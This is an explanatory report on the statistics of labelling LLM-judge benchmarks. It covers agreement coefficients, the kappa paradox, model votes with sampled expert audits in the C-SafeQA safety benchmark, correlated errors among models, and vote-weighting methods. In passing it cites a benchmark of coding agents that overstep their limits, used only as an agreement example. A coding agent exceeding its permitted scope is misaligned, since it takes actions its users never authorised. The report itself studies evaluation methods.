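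A judge can raise few false alarms and still miss many errors. If it flagged one obvious error and nothing else, it would have no false alarms. In the table, Qwen3-235B has the lowest share of false alarms, at 13% of its flags, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. But GPT-OSS-120B correctly flagged 362 steps and Qwen3-235B only 216. If the annotators were right, Qwen3-235B missed at least 146 faulty steps that GPT-OSS-120B caught. The number that both missed is unknown. To find missed errors, people would have to label a random sample of unflagged steps from scratch.

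The annotators read each judge's argument before giving their own verdict, so anchoring may have led them to accept some flags that they would not have raised themselves. Because they all read the same arguments, anchoring could also have increased their agreement with each other, which was high on the 15 transcripts that all three labelled. After those 15, only one person labelled each transcript, and a senior annotator periodically reviewed the work.

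### Where people are the weaker source

Adding annotators doesn't help when none of them knows the answer. In an EduPanel video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I. It replicates before the division starts. The LLM judge caught the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A label based on their blind ratings would have been wrong despite near-unanimous support.

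Annotators also struggle to judge hard mathematics and code. They can miss a bug like the one in RM-Bench's rounding function, and may be unable to check a long proof if they have not worked in the field. Yan and colleagues left proofs out of VerifyBench because they thought checking them required specialised methods, such as formal languages that let a computer verify each step. On such material, annotators are more useful when they compare a response with a trusted answer, or read the reasoning after the result has been matched to an answer key, than when they judge correctness unaided.

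Crowd labels can also be weak on everyday questions. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 30 of their own test items, each with two responses, and compared the crowd's majority labels with theirs using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.62 on whether a response leaked private information and 0.39 on whether it omitted something important. The low score on omissions is probably partly because annotators saw the two responses but not the emails and files that the agent had consulted, so they could hardly notice a fact that both responses had left out.

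Some LLM judges did about as well as the crowd without seeing any human labels. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 on leaks and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.38 on omissions, although the average across four judges was 0.45 on leaks and 0.29 on omissions. With only 60 responses, the margin of error on each figure is probably around ±0.2, so these results cannot show whether the crowd or the best judge is better. Tamber and colleagues also point out that people can legitimately differ about privacy, so some of the crowd's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements with the authors' labels.

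## Measuring how far annotators agree

When several annotators label the same items, benchmark developers usually publish a figure for how often the annotators agreed. The simplest is a percentage, but percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare because annotators who guess also agree some of the time, at a rate that depends on the labels. Researchers therefore also use coefficients that correct for chance agreement. The same coefficients can measure agreement between two models, or between a judge and the reference labels.

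### Raw agreement and chance

With two raters, raw agreement is the share of items to which both give the same label. With three or more, researchers use two definitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the items on which everyone agrees, while others count the pairs of raters who agree. In Multimodal RewardBench, for example, all three annotators agreed about a response's correctness in 75% of cases. In the other 25% they split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agreed, which brings pairwise agreement on the same labels to about 83%.

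Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw agreement can mislead. One is the number of labels. Raters who pick at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. The other is how common each label is. If two raters each give one label to 95% of items and the other to 5%, at random, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

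### Three chance-corrected coefficients

**Cohen's kappa** is for two raters who label all the same items. If Po is their raw agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

To find Pe, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds the results. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One calls 30% of them statements and the other 40%, so Pe is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35. The raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A negative kappa means raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

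**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to several raters. If n raters label an item, and n1 of them choose the first label, n2 the second and so on, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs that match:

[n1(n1 − 1) + n2(n2 − 1) + ...] / [n(n − 1)].

Po is the average over all items. Pe is p1² + p2² + ..., where p1, p2 and so on are each label's share of all ratings. The formula is then the same as Cohen's. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but they can come from different people.

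**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each crowd worker labels only some of the items. It also lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale they often use the squared difference, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 as a disagreement of 16. With plain categories and no missing ratings, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. *SPOT* (2025), a French dataset of online conversations, reports both for three raters on 500 items, and they differ only in the fourth decimal place, at 0.8036 and 0.8037.

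James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out which measures suit which data. For the main item formats in judge benchmarks, the choices are roughly these:

| Item format | Raters | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice, best of four, safe or unsafe | Two, with no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
| Pairwise choice, best of four, safe or unsafe | Three or more, same number per item | Fleiss' kappa |
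| Pairwise choice, best of four, safe or unsafe | Any number, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ratings on a scale | Two, with no gaps | Weighted kappa (Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses) or alpha |
| Ratings on a scale | Three or more, or with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |

### What counts as good agreement

Many papers translate these numbers into words. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, values above 0.61 are "substantial" and values above 0.81 are "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter. He asks for at least 0.8, allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, and rejects anything lower. A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's convention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for preference judgments and calls it "fair", a standard label for that range. James notes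 that none of these thresholds is universally accepted.

The bands also don't account for sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for SPOT's alpha runs from 0.75 to 0.86, so even 500 items with three ratings each are too few to tell whether the true value is above or below 0.8.

Another difficulty is that the coefficients describe individual raters, whereas a reference label often combines the judgments of several. If correct and incorrect responses were equally common in Multimodal RewardBench, pairwise agreement of 83% would give a kappa of 0.67, which only just meets Krippendorff's minimum. But by the earlier estimate, the majority label is wrong for only about 2% of responses. Pooled labels can therefore be fairly accurate even when kappa is modest, provided that raters don't tend to make the same mistakes.

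### Four judges on legal answers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward-model benchmark built from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each question six times, each time with a different set of legal passages, producing 2,400 answers. Half of the sets lacked the passage needed to answer the question, and in those cases the model should have declined.

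GPT-OSS-120B labelled all the answers, and three other models labelled them again to test how much the labels depended on the choice of judge. The judges first decided whether each answer attempted the question. For the 1,139 answers that did, they also decided whether the passages supported the answer (faithfulness), whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. Raw agreement here is the average over the six pairs of judges.

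| What the judges labelled | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer attempts the question | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Whether it is correct | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Whether it is complete | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |
| Whether the passages support it (faithfulness) | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |

For faithfulness, the correction works out as

(84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 9.6 / 25.3 = 0.38,

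and for correctness as

(94.2 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 19.5 / 25.3 = 0.77.

Franzone and colleagues say the kappa for faithfulness was low because 86% of answers were labelled "fully supported". Two judges who each gave that label to 86% of answers at random would both choose it about 74% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the chance agreement. If chance agreement had been 50%, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.69.

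But high chance agreement cannot fully explain the lower kappa for faithfulness, because it is just as high for correctness, where kappa is twice as large. The judges also disagreed more often about faithfulness. Two judges gave different labels to 15.7% of answers, compared with 5.8% for correctness. Faithfulness has four possible labels, and "fully" supported is probably hard to distinguish from "partially" supported. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that when one judge found an answer less than fully supported, a second judge gave it the same label less than half the time. For the rarer of the two correctness labels, presumably "incorrect", a second judge agreed about 80% of the time.

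The disagreement also affects the benchmark's preference pairs. Franzone and colleagues used the labels to build 1,220 pairs, each with a preferred answer, and found that the other judges' labels preserved the preference in 91.7% of them. But 957 of the pairs depend only on whether each answer attempted the question, which the judges almost never disagree about. The preference was preserved in only about 62% of the 263 pairs that depend on faithfulness, correctness or completeness. Most of the others probably became ties, since only 15 pairs reversed.

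### High agreement with a low kappa

Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". It arises when one label is much more common than the others, even if the raters are careful. Suppose two raters each correctly label 90% of safe replies and 90% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of replies regardless of how many are unsafe. If half are unsafe, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25.

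When one label is rare, kappa also depends on very few items. If two raters each flag five of 100 replies as unsafe, kappa is 0.79 when they share four flags and 0.58 when they share three. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents that overstep their limits, kappa between a judge and human annotators was 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly below zero for two others, mainly because those two were so rare.

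The same thing happens on rating scales when almost every item gets a similar rating. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for ratings of legal summaries, even though the ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators had an alpha of −0.04 for the coherence of some explanations, although 92% of their scores were within a point of each other. Neither result suggests careless work, but such ratings would still be a poor basis for a judge benchmark because they don't reliably show which items are better.

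Some researchers avoid kappa on skewed sets. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance, so with two labels it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. AC1 uses a chance estimate that stays low when one label dominates. Both can overstate agreement on skewed sets, where kappa can understate it. Two raters who label at random, calling 95% of replies safe, would score 0.81 on PABAK and about 0.9 on AC1.

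Reporting several measures of agreement is more informative than reporting one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement. Adding the number of items with each label would let readers see whether a low kappa reflects widespread disagreement or a few rare cases.

### Exact match and kappa on judge benchmarks

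Judge benchmarks mostly report exact match, the share of verdicts that match the reference label. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared exact match with Cohen's kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. They ran the judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off or limited where possible. They collected about 541,000 verdicts, including repeated runs and runs with the answers swapped.

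| Benchmark | Items | Range of kappa | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its exact-match rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, even though it matched 85% of labels.

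Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between exact match and kappa, explains only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels: A, B and tie. If they were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and an exact match of 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the study leaves out of exact match but appears to include in kappa. In the original MT-Bench results, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, or 0.70 after correcting for chance agreement of 50%. With ties included, agreement was 66%, or 0.49 after correcting for chance agreement of 33%. Counting the ties therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop from 0.85 to 0.49.

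On the other two benchmarks, the two labels are equally common, so chance agreement is 50%, kappa is twice the exact match minus 1, and the gap between them equals the judge's error rate. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10. The gap is smallest on RewardBench mainly because judges make the fewest mistakes there. Balanced labels keep chance agreement as low as possible, whereas Norman and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that balanced labels raise it.

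Kappa adds little to accuracy on a balanced two-label benchmark. It is more useful on MT-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth by exact match but thirteenth by kappa, probably because of how it handled ties. On pairwise items, kappa also depends on the order of the answers. The usual program for running RewardBench with LLM judges always puts the preferred answer first, so the reference label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and kappa is zero for any judge that makes a mistake. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get meaningful values.

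### Rankings and a checking protocol

Judges' rankings also changed a great deal between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues put the largest shift at 14 places, but their detailed table shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stays in the top three on every benchmark in the table.

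Some of this movement is probably noise. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, which is too little to rank them reliably. But a judge may also be good at predicting the preferences in MT-Bench and bad at finding the correct answers in JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

- Report kappa or alpha next to exact match, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
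- Run every comparison in both orders and measure how far the judge favours one position.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times, with saved responses switched off and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
- If the judge is highly consistent across repeats, with a reliability above 0.95, confirm that its share of verdicts for one position is within 10 points of 50% before calling it reliable.

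These five checks are sensible, though the cut-offs of 0.95 and 10 points are conventions, as the verbal bands are. None of them tests whether the reference labels are right, so a judge could pass them all and still have a misleading score.

### Agreement is not accuracy

High agreement shows that raters applied the instructions in the same way, but they may all be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same false account. In EduPanel, 12 experts accepted the same mistaken explanation of cell division, which would have counted as agreement under any coefficient. James adds that oversimplified or biased instructions can raise agreement by giving everyone the same wrong rule. Models can share mistakes too, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among their four judges is no substitute for checks by legal experts.

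Agreement between a judge's own repeated verdicts is even weaker evidence. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs. But it strongly favoured answers in one position. On JudgeBench, its kappa was only 0.29, and it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the order of the answers was reversed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small older model, Llama 3 8B, score 300 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of them the same score each time, but its scores were on average 23 points higher than those of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another.

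## Model votes followed by sampled human checks

Few developers can afford to have experts label tens of thousands of records, so many let models vote on every item and have people check only a sample. C-SafeQA, the Chinese safety benchmark released in September 2026, is a good case because people also check labels on which the models agreed. Each of its 37,660 records is a question with one model's reply.

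### How C-SafeQA got its labels

Yang and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 judge every record independently. The next step depended on how much the three models agreed.

| Agreement tier | Provisional label | Share audited by experts |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Their shared label | 20% |
| Two against one | The verdict of a fourth model, Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| All three differ | The verdict of Opus 4.8 | 80% |

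All three can differ because a record can be safe, unsafe or disputed.

Opus 4.8's verdict becomes the provisional label even if it contradicts two models that agreed, which is not obviously better than a majority vote. Suppose a label can only be safe or unsafe, all four models are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. After a two-to-one split, the majority and the fourth model are each right in 90% of cases. The fourth verdict is still useful as an extra vote. If it agrees with the majority, which happens about 82% of the time, their label is right in almost 99% of cases. If it agrees with the minority, the vote is tied and both labels are equally likely to be right.

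Three safety experts audited the sampled records, labelling each one independently before comparing labels. If they disagreed, they discussed the record with reference to the relevant part of the policy and settled on a final label, which overrode all the models' labels. A program also ran consistency checks and flagged doubtful records for another look, but it did not set labels. The finished benchmark has 30,116 safe records, 7,079 unsafe ones and 465 disputed ones, most of which involve encoded text.

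Yang and colleagues also did not include any of the four labelling models among the seven safety judges that C-SafeQA evaluates, so no judge is scored against labels it helped to produce. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because GPT-4o and Claude had helped to label its factuality items, and the judges in the study included models from the same families.

Some projects don't have people check the labels that models agree with. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, had three commercial models vote on the existing labels of 34 Chinese datasets. They kept every label that matched the majority and sent only the mismatches to annotators. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) took a similar approach to labels that mark whether summaries contain made-up facts. It kept a label if two models both agreed with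 it, and people settled only the conflicts. The models scored higher against the new labels, but the procedure favours that result because it can correct labels that both models contradict and leaves in place any wrong label that both confirm.

### Figures missing from the paper

Yang and colleagues do not report how many records fell into each tier, how often the experts agreed before discussion, or how often they overturned a model's label. Without the tier sizes, the share that people checked could be anywhere from 20% to 80% of the sampled tiers combined. It is probably near the low end, because strong models tend to agree on clear cases. If 85% of records were unanimous, 13% split two to one and 2% split three ways, the experts would have checked about 24% of the benchmark, and models alone would have decided the other 28,700 or so labels.

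The overturn rate is the most serious omission, because readers could use it to estimate how many of the unchecked labels are wrong. In the same example, the experts would have checked about 6,400 unanimous labels. If they had overturned 2% of them, the margin of error would be only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues presumably have the data to calculate the overturn rate.

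How often the experts agreed before discussion would show how to interpret the overturned labels. If they nearly always agreed, an overturned label is probably a model's mistake, but if they often disagreed, some overturned labels may be judgement calls.

Outsiders cannot fill these gaps from the published data. The records do not include the labelling models' votes or show which labels a person checked, so researchers cannot rescore the judges on the checked records alone. The labelling models' prompts are also private.

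Other papers show that such figures are easy to report. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can justify decisions made under rules, three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 automatic labels of whether a justification was complete. The final human label differed from the automatic one in 93 cases (13%). The paper then repeats its analysis with the human labels, so readers can see how much the findings depend on the automatic ones.

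For *SciIntBench* (2026), which covers research integrity, three people labelled 997 responses. All three gave the same label to 88.3% of them (Fleiss' kappa 0.878), and each pair agreed on between 90.5% and 93.2%. The two LLM judges agreed on 96.3% of a much larger set. They may have applied the rubric more consistently than the people did, or they may share tendencies that people lack.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports overturn rates by level of model agreement, and its results favour model votes. A panel of 21 models voted on attributes and other labels for products sold online. An expert overturned none of 100 unanimous labels and 12 of 300 on which the models had split. A second expert relabelled the same 400 items and overturned none of the unanimous labels and 5 of the split ones. Unanimous labels were clearly reliable on this task, but even if 3% of them were wrong, a sample of 100 would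 have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The gap between 12 and 5 shows how much an overturn rate can depend on who does the checking.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

The case for accepting unanimous labels rests on a simple calculation. Suppose three models each get a safe-or-unsafe label right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. Unanimous labels are therefore wrong in

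0.001 / (0.729 + 0.001) = 0.14%

of cases, which is better than most human labelling.

Now suppose that 4% of items fool all three models, perhaps because a reply looks like a harmless translation. On the other 96%, the models are right 90% of the time and err independently, as before. All three are right on 0.96 × 0.729 = 70.0% of items and wrong on 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.001 = 4.1%. The share of unanimous labels that are wrong becomes

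0.041 / (0.700 + 0.041) = 5.5%.

The rate is about 40 times higher, although each model's accuracy has fallen only from 90% to 86.4%. If the models did better on the other items, keeping each one's overall accuracy at 90%, the rate would still be 4.8%. The increase therefore comes almost entirely from the shared errors.

In the C-SafeQA example with 85% of records unanimous, the experts would leave about 25,600 unanimous labels unchecked. An error rate of 0.14% would mean about 35 wrong labels among them, and 5.5% would mean about 1,400. The models' votes cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the models are right or wrong.

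Adding more models does not solve this. With nine models instead of three, and all of them still giving the same wrong label on 4% of items, 9.7% of unanimous labels would be wrong. Each added model sometimes errs on an item the others label correctly, which reduces the number of correct unanimous labels. The number of wrong unanimous labels hardly changes, so their share grows. The 9.7% figure is close to the 9.1% error rate among unanimous labels in Kohli's test, where independent errors would have given about 0.02%. The match is partly a coincidence, because Kohli's models were individually right only about two thirds of the time.

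A random audit of unanimous labels can reveal this problem, which is a strength of C-SafeQA's design, but it corrects only the labels it samples. If 5.5% of the unanimous labels were wrong, checking 20% of them would fix only about a fifth of the errors. To fix more, the developers would have to act on what they found, for instance by relabelling every record of a type that the experts kept correcting. The audit can also miss small groups of errors. If five records share the same mistake, a 20% sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their review can miss systematic errors shared by the labelling models.

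Developers can also use unanimous model votes to choose which questions people should check. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, all usable answers from a panel of three models chose the same option, which differed from the published label. The label might be wrong, or the models might have made the same mistake, so the paper treats these questions as candidates for human review and does not change their labels.

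### Do different models make different mistakes?

The evidence suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Developers who pick the strongest available models as labellers will therefore get fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors may be shared.

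Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how accuracy and correlation combine. In terms of safety labels, let p1 and p2 be the shares of unsafe replies that two models wrongly call safe, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both models miss the same reply with probability

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2)).

If each model misses 10% of unsafe replies and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%.

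The usual remedy is to choose models from different companies, as Yang and colleagues did. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps with 15 openly available models, using probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) to read each model's verdict on whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two models that each miss 10%, the same drop in correlation reduces shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting each model's miss rate to 7% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them further, to 2.8%.

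Kohli also found little benefit from mixing families. Two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. This may matter for C-SafeQA, where Claude Opus 4.8 settles splits in which a Gemini model has already voted. C-SafeQA uses newer models, but if the two still share many errors, Opus 4.8 would often side with Gemini when Gemini is wrong.

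Kohli converts correlation into a number of effective votes. With k models and an average correlation of φ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Three models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 1.7 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On 1,000 items from the first RewardBench, where the task is much closer to what LLM judges usually do, the average correlation was 0.44 and nine models were worth 2.0 independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

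Models can also err in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four of the 14 votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Developers can set the threshold to suit their models, but they need human labels to find out which way the models err. C-SafeQA's routing is cautious because one dissenting vote sends a record to a fourth model.

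C-SafeQA's results include an example of shared errors, though it comes from the judges under test and not the labelling models. On two of the 21 types of adversarial question, each of the seven safety judges missed at least 73% of the unsafe replies. If those seven had voted on the labels, the majority would have called most of these replies safe. The labelling process evidently did much better here, since it marked 1,722 of the 2,152 replies as unsafe. It is unclear how much of the difference came from better models and how much from the experts.

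The same problem arises when one model votes repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current models would get more of these questions right.

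Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask models about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. The count misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A safety benchmark could try the same method by asking whether a reply breaks the policy and, separately, whether it complies.

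### Weighting the votes

A simple majority vote counts every model equally, even if some are much more accurate than others. Dawid–Skene aggregation, published in 1979, estimates each model's accuracy from the votes, without human labels. It starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote, and calculates how often each model departs from them in each direction. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to models that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the labels and error rates stop changing.

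If a model is right with probability a, whichever label is correct, its vote gets a weight of

log(a / (1 − a)).

A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better model can therefore outvote five of the weaker ones.

The method assumes that the models err independently given the true label. Under that assumption, three agreeing votes from models with 90% accuracy give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 that the label is right, which is the same 0.14% error rate as before. If two of the models always gave the same answer, the odds would be only 81 to 1. Shared errors can also distort the weights, because models that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so appear accurate, while a better model that disagrees with them appears unreliable.

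Kohli's results show that the method may help little. On one set of 1,000 items, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and a plain majority vote 72.0%. On another set, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. On the other two, including the RewardBench items, the two methods were practically equal. The best single model beat both methods on every set except the first, where the majority vote was ahead by 0.2 points. Finding the best model requires some human labels, though.

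Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to estimate the dependence between models as well as their accuracy. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each set of votes a probability of the form

P(votes | true label) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

Here Jⱼ is 1 if model j votes "unsafe" and 0 if it votes "safe". hⱼ reflects how readily model j votes "unsafe", and Wⱼₖ reflects how strongly models j and k tend to vote "unsafe" together. The second sum covers each pair of models once. If every Wⱼₖ is zero, the models are independent and the method reduces to a weighted vote.

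In the simpler of the two versions, the W values are the same for safe and unsafe items, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the overlap between models. In the fuller version, the W values depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about that label. For instance, models might split their votes on safe items but vote together on unsafe ones, sometimes all incorrectly. A unanimous "safe" vote could then be evidence that an item is unsafe. In principle, this version can overrule a unanimous vote, which neither majority voting nor Dawid–Skene would do with models that are better than chance.

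Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with six models on three tasks.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same dependence for both labels | Ising, dependence varies with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

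The gains are large, but the comparison leaves out the best single model, the baseline that beat the panel in most of Kohli's tests. Even the best results disagree with the datasets' labels on 10% to 32% of items, far too many for a benchmark to rely on these votes alone. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their theory covers the ideal rule but not yet the approximate procedure that estimates it from data.

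This approach would be hard to apply with only three labelling models. Three safe-or-unsafe votes can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns supply seven independent numbers. Dawid–Skene has exactly seven unknowns here: two error rates for each model and the share of unsafe items. No information is left to test whether the models are independent. The fuller Ising model has 13 unknowns, too many for the votes to determine. With six labelling models, it has 43 unknowns and the votes supply 63 numbers. With three, the obvious source for the missing information is audited labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to check how well the estimated probabilities match reality.

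### Questions the models cannot answer

Weighting the votes cannot add knowledge that none of the models has. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer to a question they would get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. Before the test, they corrected 15 of those 40 references, which were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

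Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three human annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". A response with any error counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The judge had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or the expert's answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the annotators.

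| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

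Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly. An expert reference brought most judges back to about the level they reached unaided on questions they could answer, so although the questions they got wrong may also be harder to grade, that cannot be the main reason. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as the reference generally made its grading worse. The pattern was similar when judges marked single responses as correct or incorrect. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with an expert reference.

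The improvement may be somewhat overstated. The human annotators also saw the expert's answer, so a mistake in it could have led people and judges to the same wrong verdict. This is less likely because the finance professionals had checked each reference. The judges are also from 2024, and current models would get fewer of these questions wrong. The problem would probably return on harder questions, which benchmark developers look for as models improve.

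A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer, pooling all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with expert references edited to be wrong. Developers can therefore save time by having a model draft the references, as long as people check them. One reference also serves every response to the same question, so 160 references by finance professionals covered 960 responses in this study.

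In C-SafeQA, the closest thing to a reference answer is the policy point that each question tests. There are 269 of these points, so explaining each one carefully to the labelling models would take far less work than labelling 37,660 replies by hand. Yang and colleagues say that annotators judged each reply against the relevant policy, but the labelling prompts are private, so it is unclear how much of that policy the models saw.

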